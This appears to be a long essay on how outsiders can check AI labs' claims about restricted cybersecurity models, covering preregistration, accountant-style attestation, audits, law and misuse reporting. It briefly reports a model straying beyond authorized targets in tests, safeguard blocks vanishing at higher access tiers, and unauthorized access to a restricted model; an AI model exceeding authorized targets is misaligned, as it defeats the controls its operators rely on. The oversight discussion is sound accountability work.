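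The lab can now truthfully announce that maintainers confirmed 67% of its model's findings across 100 open-source projects. A skeptic could look up all 670 CVE records, recompute the hashes and write to all 100 maintainers without finding anything wrong. But a company that used the model on its own software should expect about 40% of findings to be confirmed. Real projects also differ in how easy they are to scan, so reporting only the best 100 would probably mislead readers even more than in this example.

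With the entry, a reader can see within a minute that the lab registered 1,000 projects and reported on 100. The reader can't work out the true rate, which would be 7% if maintainers had confirmed none of the missing 9,000 findings and 97% if they had confirmed all of them. But the reader knows that the rate for the whole program could be far from the announced 67%, and can ask the lab for the missing results.

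Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both the number of projects it had scanned by May and the smaller number it had sent reports to. But outsiders lack a list from before the scans, which would let them check whether the larger number is complete.

Labs publish their results on their own websites, so they have no equivalent of the journal editors to require registration. Security conferences could require a registry entry for papers about AI-found vulnerabilities, and companies that buy access could write the report date into their contracts. Journalists could mention whether a lab had registered the figure they are quoting. The editors' experience suggests that making a rule is easier than checking whether people follow it. A lab could save outsiders the hours that COMPare spent on each trial by printing each registered measure next to its result and any change to the plan. Outside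 analysts such as Garrity already compare Anthropic's figures with each other, and would probably compare them with a registry entry too.

### Secret targets, changing plans and programs that aren't experiments

A public list of targets might help attackers. The risk seems small for widely used software, since attackers already know which projects are popular, and a plan to scan a project doesn't reveal that it has a flaw. A cautious lab can still publish a hash of the list with the rest of the entry, then reveal the list itself with the report. It should also number the entries that contain hashes and promise to reveal every list, so that it can't register ten lists and reveal only the one with the best results.

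A harder problem is that outsiders can't see when a scan begins. A medical trial is difficult to start in secret because hospitals, ethics committees and patients all take part, but a lab could scan 1,000 projects privately, look at the results and only then register its plan. The random draw in the example entry stops the lab from choosing the projects that suit it, even if it has already scanned all 20,000, because a public lottery picks the 1,000 after the lab registers the full list. The lab could still use its earlier scans to pick flattering measures. That would be harder if it used the same measures in every entry or adopted measures that somebody else had written.

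Programs also change as they run, for example when a better model comes out or the maintainers ask for fewer reports. The lab can explain each change in a dated amendment and state whether anyone had seen results by then. An amendment for each change Anthropic made to its dashboard definitions between May and November would have needed only a sentence or two. COMPare followed its own rule when it added two measures at the end of its study and said in the article that they weren't in the original plan.

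The most serious objection is that a program like Glasswing is meant to get flaws fixed and isn't an experiment. But registration doesn't stop a lab from acting on a critical flaw in a project that wasn't on its list. The lab can report the flaw to the maintainer at once and put it in a separate part of the results, as researchers do with findings they weren't looking for. Registration also can't show what would have happened without the program, because there is no comparison group. Still, when a lab publishes a true positive rate and invites readers to draw conclusions about its model, it is using the program as an experiment, and the figure needs the same protection as a trial result.

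Staff might also focus on improving the registered measure and neglect the program's purpose. A lab could raise the share of its findings that are confirmed by reporting only the most obvious bugs. The example entry therefore has two main measures that are hard to improve by the same trick. A lab that reported only obvious bugs would usually get fewer serious flaws patched.

Much of what partners do inside their own systems is too varied to plan this way, but a lab can still register how it will survey them about it. If Anthropic had registered its partner survey's questions, date and number of recipients, readers could have seen how many partners didn't answer and whether Anthropic left out any of the answers.

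## Attestation and testing by independent parties

A registered plan shows what a lab meant to count, but the lab still does the counting. When the records have to stay secret, outsiders need someone else to look at them and report back. An attestation is a statement by a party other than the lab that it examined a stated claim and found that it holds. Other kinds of support can look like attestations:

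- An endorsement is praise that doesn't test a stated claim. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, quotes the chief technology officer of OpenSSL on "the high quality of the reports" from Aisle, Fort's company. OpenSSL had to deal with those reports, so the praise means something, but it doesn't confirm any figure.
- A replication repeats some of the work without using the lab's records. It can show that another model gets the same result, but not how often the lab got it.
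- An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records and claims, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it. An audit can end in an attestation, but an attestation can also cover a single number.

Journalists don't always distinguish attestation from testing. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes the UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview as an audit, but the institute, a government body, was testing the model's capabilities, not how Anthropic ran Glasswing.

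The worth of an attestation depends on who chose and paid the party that gives it, what that party saw, which claim it examined, what standard it applied, and whether it could have published an unfavorable result. If a lab can keep unfavorable reports private, readers see only the favorable ones, just as doctors once saw mostly the successful antidepressant trials.

### How sure an accountant is

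Accountants use standard wording to state how thoroughly they checked something. The examples below are invented statements about real figures from Anthropic's November dashboard, which does not include an accountant's report.

**Reasonable assurance** is what investors get from an audit of a company's accounts. The accountant collects enough evidence to make a serious error unlikely and then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the total of 5,087 reports is fairly stated, in all material respects, under Anthropic's definitions." To give that opinion, the accountant would have to trace a sample of reports to the emails Anthropic sent, write to some of the maintainers and look for double counting. These checks, if done in the summer, would have had a good chance of catching the duplicates Anthropic removed in the autumn, since about one report in four repeated another.

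**Limited assurance** takes less work, mainly interviews and comparisons between figures. The accountant gives only a negative conclusion: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure of 629 patches is materially misstated." This statement could be true even if the figure were wrong, because the accountant might not have looked where the error was.

With **agreed-upon procedures**, the client and the accountant agree on exact steps beforehand, and the accountant reports the results without an opinion: "We chose 60 of the 629 patches at random and looked for each change in the project's public code. We found 57." Readers decide whether the three missing patches matter. American accountants also classify this work as attestation, though it doesn't meet the definition above unless someone concludes that the claim holds.

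Agreed-upon procedures would suit vulnerability counts well. To give an opinion, an accountant needs suitable criteria to measure the claim against, and there is no settled standard for what counts as one vulnerability. An opinion on the 94.2% true positive rate would confirm only that Anthropic had followed its own definition, which includes duplicates. An agreed-upon procedures report avoids that problem because it lists the steps performed and their results without giving an opinion, and a lab could publish one with every update.

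### The six security firms

The table applies the same questions to the main witnesses in Glasswing's case.

| Witness | Who chose and paid it | What it saw | What it can speak to | Free to publish bad results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six security firms | Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic passed on | Whether a finding is a real bug, and how severe | Not stated |
| Partners | Anthropic admits them and gives credits; they pay their own staff | Their own code | What the model found in their systems | Yes, since May |
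| Maintainers | Nobody | Reports about their own software | Whether a report describes a vulnerability | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government; labs give access | The model | Whether the model can carry out a simulated attack | Yes, but it needs the labs' cooperation |
| Aisle | Itself | Public code | Whether other models find the same flaws | Yes, and it competes with Anthropic |

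The firms come closest to giving attestations. A firm's verdict on a single finding is good evidence, because the firm has run the code itself and the maintainer can soon catch a mistake. The firms also sometimes disagree with Claude. By November they had rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed and lowered many of the critical ratings.

The firms' total is weaker evidence than their individual verdicts. Anthropic chose the firms, chose which findings they saw, defined "valid" and published the results. Its May figures for serious flaws also include "a small number of cases" that its own staff assessed, and readers can't separate those from the firms' verdicts.

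Fees can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. The six firms have reviewed an average of more than 1,000 findings each, so a small specialist firm could easily exceed that share. Anthropic doesn't state on its dashboard how much it pays the firms or on what basis. A firm paid for each report to a maintainer would have a direct incentive to confirm doubtful bugs, which a firm paid for each review would not.

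A firm can also gain credit from a confirmed flaw. Calif, for example, shares public credit for nine vulnerabilities in Garrity's April list. If Calif helped find any of these and then judged them, it was checking its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. A second firm should review such findings.

Anthropic could test the firms fairly cheaply. It could send the same 100 findings to two firms without telling either, and publish how often they agreed. It could also slip in reports of flaws that maintainers had already fixed, with the fixed code attached, to see how often a firm confirmed a bug that wasn't there. Each of the six firms could also sign and publish its own totals, which together should add up to Anthropic's, and state how Anthropic pays it.

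### What maintainers can vouch for

Maintainers are the most independent of the outside parties who can confirm Glasswing's findings. Anthropic selects them only indirectly, by choosing which software to scan, and doesn't pay them to accept reports. It does fund open-source security, including through a partnership with a project that helps maintainers process bug reports, but a maintainer loses little by rejecting a finding. Maintainers also know their software better than an outside firm does. When they publish an advisory, they confirm the finding publicly despite having good reason to avoid the extra work.

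Unfortunately, maintainers have given few verdicts. By November they had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings. The other 4,458 had no known patch, and any reply from a maintainer could have been a rejection. Each project also applies its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers accepted nearly all of one batch as bugs but rejected most of it as vulnerabilities, and another project might have issued advisories for some of the same bugs.

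A maintainer can't vouch for the program as a whole either. The wolfSSL team knows that the certificate flaw was real and when the report arrived, but it can't tell how many other projects received a false alarm that week.

### The partners' ten thousand flaws

Anthropic gave two accounts of who found the more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity flaws it reported in May. In the opening paragraph of the update, it wrote that "we and our approximately 50 partners" had found them, but further down it credited the partners alone.

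Claude had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical in Anthropic's own scans. If the ten thousand included those, the partners might have found fewer than 4,000. But Anthropic also wrote that most partners had each found hundreds. If at least 26 of the 50 found 200 or more each, together they found at least 5,200. So the second description is probably right, which gives an average of about 200 flaws per partner.

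Only a small part of the total is attributed to a named company. Cloudflare's bugs included 400 rated high or critical, or 4% of ten thousand. Anthropic also cited Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws, but it described Mozilla as an outside tester, so the partners' total may not include them. Mozilla has published how it counted and rated those flaws. For the remaining 9,600 or so, readers have only Anthropic's summary of what unnamed companies told it.

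Anthropic didn't say who had rated these flaws as serious. In its own open-source scans, reviewers confirmed 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings. If the partners passed on Claude's ratings unchecked, and the same share were correct, about 6,200 of the ten thousand flaws would still count as serious. If the partners had already checked the ratings, the total doesn't need this adjustment. Anthropic wrote in June that partners were working with third parties to triage the model's findings, which suggests that at least some partners had checked the ratings, but it didn't say what share of the findings they had checked by May.

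Partners are believable when they report flaws in their own systems, because admitting to 400 serious flaws is embarrassing and their engineers had to look at the bugs to fix them. They are less impartial about the model itself, because they received free credits and early access to a tool their competitors may not have. Some launch partners, such as Google and Microsoft, have also invested in Anthropic.

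There is also indirect evidence. Anthropic pointed out that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anyone can look up a company's patches, and the rise in serious CVEs in June is consistent with these examples. This evidence makes a total in the thousands believable, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the total is closer to six thousand or ten thousand.

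ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners can now speak for themselves, even to the media. Each could publish a count of flaws, the share it had verified and who rated their severity. Partners that prefer to stay anonymous could give these figures to an accountant. Auditors check a company's cash by writing directly to its bank rather than relying on the company's copy of the statement. An accountant could likewise write to all 50 partners and publish the total number of flaws, how many partners replied and how many of the flaws someone had checked. This would take a few weeks and wouldn't reveal any of the flaws.

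### Tests of the models by the UK AI Security Institute

The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. Mythos Preview had completed the two ranges that Anthropic cited in its May update, but by the end of the year those were no longer the hardest. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every completed run. The network was well secured and had no weaknesses planted for the models to find. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

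The institute is a fairly reliable source on its own subject. It writes its own tests and doesn't sell models. It also publishes failures, for example that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the same network. Its December report disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended, and that nobody was defending the network. A lab's own announcement might well have left out the error. The institute's main weakness is that it depends on labs for pre-release access to models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

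Other outside evidence in the May update was less independent than it looked. Anthropic cited two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview did best, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and disclosed later in the post that it had supported the development of both. That support doesn't make the results wrong, but a reader who stopped before the disclosure would have thought Anthropic had nothing to do with the tests.

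Even a perfect capability test can't confirm what a program achieved. If Anthropic had sent maintainers 2,000 reports and announced 5,087, Mythos Preview would still have completed the ranges. The ranges also test breaking into networks, which is a different skill from finding flaws in source code, and neither skill ensures that maintainers release patches. A program's results depend on which projects the lab scanned, how many false alarms it sent and how quickly people could deal with its reports.

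Independent tests sometimes cover a different model from the one in the lab's claim. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, but the institute's December results are for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those results make it easier to believe that an OpenAI model could find that many flaws, but readers still have to check Mozilla's advisories to learn whether one did.

Capability tests help show whether a lab has good reason to restrict access. A model that can take over a well-secured network for $168 is clearly dangerous in the wrong hands, and this finding is more credible because it came from a government body rather than the company that sells access.

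### Aisle's attempt to reproduce the Mythos findings

Aisle tested a different claim, that finding these flaws took a model as powerful as Mythos. Its researchers extracted the relevant code for flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. Each model got one request, with no tools and no access to the rest of the program.

All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time, very few by current standards, and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder to detect. One model identified the whole problem, several identified parts of it, and one assessed the code as robust. Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task and that the system around the model matters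 more than the model. Aisle published the full transcripts, so anyone can check how it graded the answers.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Aisle reran the test on both versions, three times per model, and added the results to its post:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognized that the repaired code was safe |
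|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. Most of the perfect detection scores therefore mean very little, since a program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly. Suppose one function in 100 has a flaw and a scanner wrongly flags two thirds of the others. It would flag 66 safe functions along with the flawed one. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one, but somebody would still have to sort through the false alarms.

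*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aisle had told the models where to look and given them hints. The criticism is fair, because Aisle's request for the FreeBSD flaw mentioned that a certain length value came from the network, which comes close to describing the flaw. Mythos first had to find the function in a very large body of code. Fort had acknowledged in the original post that the tests don't show small models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

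Aisle later tried to answer this by scanning without preselected code. Aisle's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using the same small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Aisle released the scanner, so outsiders can repeat the test and count the false alarms. The new bugs are better evidence than the original flaw because Aisle already knew about that flaw when it built the scanner.

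In another post, Aisle compared itself with Anthropic using only public advisories and CVE credits, and counted three CVEs for each company in one FreeBSD release cycle. Readers can check that tally without trusting either company. But it doesn't show how much effort each put in, and Anthropic may have had more findings awaiting publication.

Aisle sells a rival service and benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos, though it makes up for much of this conflict of interest by publishing its transcripts and tools. The bigger limitation is that Aisle compared small models with Anthropic's published results without running Mythos on the same requests. Its tests can show that cheaper models could find some of the showcased flaws, but not that those models are as good as Mythos. The tests also don't cast doubt on the flaws themselves, since eight other models pointing to the same mistake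 in the same function is, if anything, further evidence that the mistake was there.

### Auditing a whole lab

Brundage and colleagues, who come from universities, nonprofits and companies, propose regular audits of leading AI developers by independent experts with access to confidential records. Several of them work for organizations that would be likely to carry out such audits. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and warn that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

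| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Obvious failures and gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
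| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The best outside assessments in January 2026 were at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They don't use "limited assurance" quite as accountants do, and they admit that work at AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

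An AAL-1 audit would add little assurance about the figures from a program like Glasswing, because auditors at that level mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they would rerun a sample of the lab's evaluations, interview staff and compare decisions with written policies. They could then find out whether a lab had scanned 2,000 projects and reported on only the best 1,000. A higher level would make sense only if someone suspected Anthropic of inventing its records, and public patches and CVE records already make large-scale invention difficult.

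Some of their other proposals would help with smaller checks. An audit report should state its scope, what it excluded and its level of assurance. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it couldn't see. A conclusion should expire when the facts behind it change. An opinion on Anthropic's dashboard from October, for example, would have needed review once the company changed how it treated duplicates.

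### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors as part of a voluntary White House accord on the safety of their most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls must cover cybersecurity, among other risks.

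The companies later agreed on dates for their commitments, including an external auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, another could pay for a demanding examination, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is right.

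An equally serious gap for outsiders is that, under the accord, the auditors report to the board's committee and the companies have not committed to publishing anything. The audits also concern whether safety controls work. A company could pass one with wrong vulnerability counts because the auditor would not have been asked to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix this by asking the auditor to check a few figures from their programs, and then publishing that part of the report.

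### What the law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a lab to have its vulnerability counts audited, though all three jurisdictions restrict false statements in some way.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers large developers' statements about how they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Large developers must also disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to involve any.

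"Catastrophic" roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The ban might cover a false statement that only vetted users can reach a dangerous model, but it probably doesn't cover an inflated number of open-source bugs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law and doesn't require independent audits either. It lets the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

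The European Union goes furthest on outside review. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, calls for independent evaluators to test such models. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find qualified evaluators. The results go mainly to regulators and cover the model's risks, not claims in a blog post about how many flaws the model found.

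### Anthropic's duty to investors

Anthropic's stock listing makes exaggeration riskier for the company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, at a valuation of about $2 trillion according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Under American securities law, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For other public statements, including blog posts, investors must show that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result.

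A web page written for customers can be enough to start such a case. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over how its website described its security practices. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the fraud claims about that page go ahead. The agency dropped the suit in 2025, so no court decided whether the page was fraudulent.

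Liability will probably discourage fabrication more than loose counting. A statement is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and few people would value a $2 trillion company differently because it had sent maintainers 4,000 reports rather than 5,000. A false account of what its best model can do would matter much more. Investors also have to allege specific facts before a court lets them demand internal documents, which is hard if the company never published anything they could check. The risk of being sued may lead lawyers to advise the company to publish fewer numbers. A signed report on agreed-upon procedures would make publishing them safer, because it would give Anthropic some evidence that it had been careful.

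### Captured auditors, costs and leaks

Auditors who depend on a client for money tend to become lenient. The accounting scandal at Enron led Congress to create a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm. Someone other than the lab would have to pay for audits at the upper two levels. These measures will be hard to apply strictly, because many of the people who understand the models best have worked for the labs and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let such people contribute to an audit but not lead it.

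A lab can reduce the problem without waiting for a new regulator. A lenient auditor has fewer ways to help the client if a public lottery picks the entries to check and the auditor publishes every step and result. The lab could also agree at the start that the report will be published whatever the auditor finds.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest labs. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, so a $1 million audit would equal 1% of that, and checking a few hundred ledger entries should cost far less. Smaller developers could struggle to pay, as Desai acknowledges, but they could start with agreed-upon procedures on their one or two main figures.

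The most serious worry is that findings could leak through an auditor. About 4,500 of the findings that Anthropic has reported had no known patch in November, and a copy of them would be very useful to an attacker. But six firms already handle unpatched findings for Anthropic, so a careful auditor would add to an existing risk rather than create a new one. The auditor could work at Anthropic's offices, on its computers, and take away only the results. Most of the useful checks don't require access to unpatched flaws. An auditor can count emails to maintainers without opening the attachments, and can examine patches, duplicates of published findings and partners' survey answers without learning how to attack anything.

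## Claims that leave no public record: access, misuse and withheld findings

A flaw in public software usually gets a public record once a fix is out, but nobody issues one when a lab refuses an applicant, suspends a user for misuse or discovers an intruder. The lab may be the only party that knows how often these things happen. Those figures would show whether access is really restricted, and the labs' case for these programs depends on that.

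### Applicants, organizations and people

Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it refused, so readers can't judge how strict the vetting is. For example, OpenAI approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak, but it could have rejected a handful of applicants or tens of thousands.

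The number of organizations with access is also a poor guide to how many people can use a model. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the first 40 or so companies. Anthropic's limit of 25 users per organization in the Specialized tier would allow about 5,000 people across 200 members. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved security companies can build OpenAI's models into products and services for their own clients, who presumably aren't counted among the 2,000.

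Outsiders can identify some admitted companies because those companies announce their admission. In August, ArmorCode announced its acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*. Secure.com's announcement, *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, came with what the company calls the first public map of how the industry uses the program. Counting such announcements gives a minimum number of admissions, but it doesn't show how many companies Anthropic turned down, because rejected companies have no reason to publicize it.

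The US government could supply a better check on the Specialized tier, since it helps vet new applicants. But its count would have to leave out the first 200 or so members, because existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without any further procedure, according to *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026).

Both labs also relax their biology safeguards for some vetted researchers. Anthropic began offering exemptions in May 2025, when it introduced stricter filters against help with biological weapons, and OpenAI announced a special access program for life science research with GPT-5 that August. Neither seems to have published how many institutions it admitted or refused. These programs would be even harder for outsiders to check than the cyber programs, because biology has no equivalent of the CVE list. A laboratory that used the model might publish a paper years later and needn't mention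 the model in it.

### Misuse by approved users

The labs have published more about how their safeguards perform in tests than about what approved users have done. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 50 attack tasks at different levels of access. Outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

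Anthropic still prohibits some uses at every level, but on tasks like these it relies on admitting the right people and noticing if one of them does something wrong. It should be able to count the cases it notices. According to an earlier version of its help page, members had to let Anthropic retain their data, which would give it records to search. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how many members it has warned or removed.

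OpenAI's test figures have a similar limit. Bot Mutiny reports that in a company test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed away from computers outside its authorized targets in 99.93% of cases, even without its usual safety instructions. That leaves about seven failures in 10,000. The test measures whether the model exceeds its instructions, so it doesn't cover misuse by a user who gives it harmful ones.

OpenAI tends to report incidents individually. Its *Security* page lists nine posts from August and September 2026, including one on the Hugging Face incident and one on a campaign to copy its models, but none has a title that suggests a regular count of misuse by approved users. Individual posts can be informative, and Hugging Face could object if OpenAI misdescribed the incident, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents OpenAI hasn't posted about.

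A misuse count is hard to interpret without context, because a lab that reported no cases might have honest users or might not have looked. A lab could also report how many accounts it reviewed and how many of the cases it learned about from someone else. If outsiders reported most of them, the lab's own monitoring would not be working well.

Outsiders can already check one kind of misuse figure from AI companies against a separate count. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit. OpenAI said it sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and the center publishes its own yearly count for each company. OpenAI also says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, across its products. Police forces received those referrals, but nobody adds up their records,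 so there is no separate total to check OpenAI's number against.

### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group guessed where the model was by using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in an earlier breach of the AI training company Mercor. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, and had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

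*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web) reports that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The statement neither confirms nor denies that the group got in. Most of the many articles about the incident repeat Bloomberg's report, so they don't confirm it independently.

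The report is probably true, because it is specific and a company that could have ruled it out quickly would have wanted to say so. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what its investigation found, so the public doesn't know how many people used the model, for how long, or what they asked it to do. Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That goes well beyond the evidence, although such guesses are hard to rebut when the lab doesn't publish its findings.

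The public learned of the access from a journalist, and might never have heard about a quieter group. California's AI law provides for a partial official record. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is due to publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. But unauthorized access counts only if it involves a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and results in death or injury. The Discord group apparently just used the model, so its case wouldn't count.

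### How companies came to report secret orders

Internet companies have faced a similar problem for years, because governments demand data about their users and often forbid the companies to discuss those demands. In April 2010 Google published its first counts of government requests, covering the second half of 2009. It listed 3,580 requests for user data from the United States and 3,663 from Brazil. It gave no number of removal requests for China, explaining that Chinese officials considered censorship demands a state secret.

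The American figures left out national security orders. These include national security letters, with which the FBI can demand some customer records without a judge's approval, and orders from a secret court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the government let companies publish a total that combined such orders with ordinary criminal requests. Facebook reported a total of between 9,000 and 10,000 requests for half a year. Google refused the offer as a step backwards for users, since readers couldn't tell how many of the requests in a total like Facebook's were national security orders.

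Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the secret court for permission to say more about the national security orders they received, and settled with the Justice Department in January 2014. The settlement let them report each type of order in bands of 1,000, starting at 0–999, or all national security orders together in bands of 250. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote this approach into law and added narrower bands, down to 100 for companies that combine all their orders and report once a year.

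Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers, including zeros, and sued in October 2014. The government argued that exact figures would show adversaries which services it was watching and which were safer to use. A district judge ruled for the government in 2020, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the figures Twitter had originally wanted to publish were ten years old.

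### What a band of 0 to 999 hides

Suppose one company receives 3 orders in the first half of a year and 990 in the second. It reports the band 0–999 both times. Another company goes from 998 orders to 1,003 and reports 0–999, then 1,000–1,999. Readers would think that orders had jumped at the second company and stayed flat at the first, where they rose 330-fold. Since the lowest band starts at zero, a company that received no orders can't say so.

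Reporting a count as a range is less informative when the count is small. "Between 50,000 and 50,999" is nearly exact, but if a lab with 2,000 approved organizations reported that it had suspended between 0 and 99 of them for misuse, the share could be anywhere from zero to almost 5%.

The government's argument for bands also applies less well to AI labs. A foreign spy might switch to an email service that receives few orders, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from learning that a lab refused 312 applicants rather than 287. Applicants might learn what to hide from a breakdown of refusals by reason, so a lab could keep the reasons broad and still give the exact total.

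### Two records of the same event

A company's count is much easier to check if someone else publishes a count of the same thing. US intelligence agencies have published yearly totals of their own orders since 2014, and the 2015 law made this mandatory. For 2013, they reported 19,212 national security letters containing 38,832 requests for information.

A reader could catch an error by adding up the companies' figures and seeing whether the total exceeds the government's, but the bands make this check largely useless. If 20 companies each report 0–999, their total could be zero, so no government figure could be too low to be consistent with theirs.

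Exact figures let outsiders compare one party's report with another's. American courts publish a yearly count of wiretap orders in criminal cases, and the large phone companies publish how many they carried out. In 2015 the lawyer Albert Gidari compared the figures for 2014 and found that four phone companies reported about three times as many wiretaps as the courts did. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since one order can go to several companies and a company might count an extension as a new wiretap. The comparison couldn't show who was wrong, so it cast as much doubt on the courts' figure as on the companies', but it gave outsiders a precise question to put to both.

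Common definitions matter for the same reason. The agencies' total for 2013 is 19,212 if a reader counts letters and 38,832 if they count the requests inside them. If one company counted letters and another counted customer accounts, their totals would not be comparable. The 2015 law helped by specifying what companies may count in each category. AI labs have no such rule, and they already describe program members as partners, organizations, workspaces or users.

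### Templates and audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to impose common definitions by law. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report twice a year on how they moderate content. The first reports came out in autumn 2023, before there was a standard form. TikTok reported that 6,125 people moderated its content in the EU. X gave its figures by language, with 2,294 moderators working in English and 81 in German. X may have counted people who work in two languages twice, so readers can't compare the two companies' staffing.

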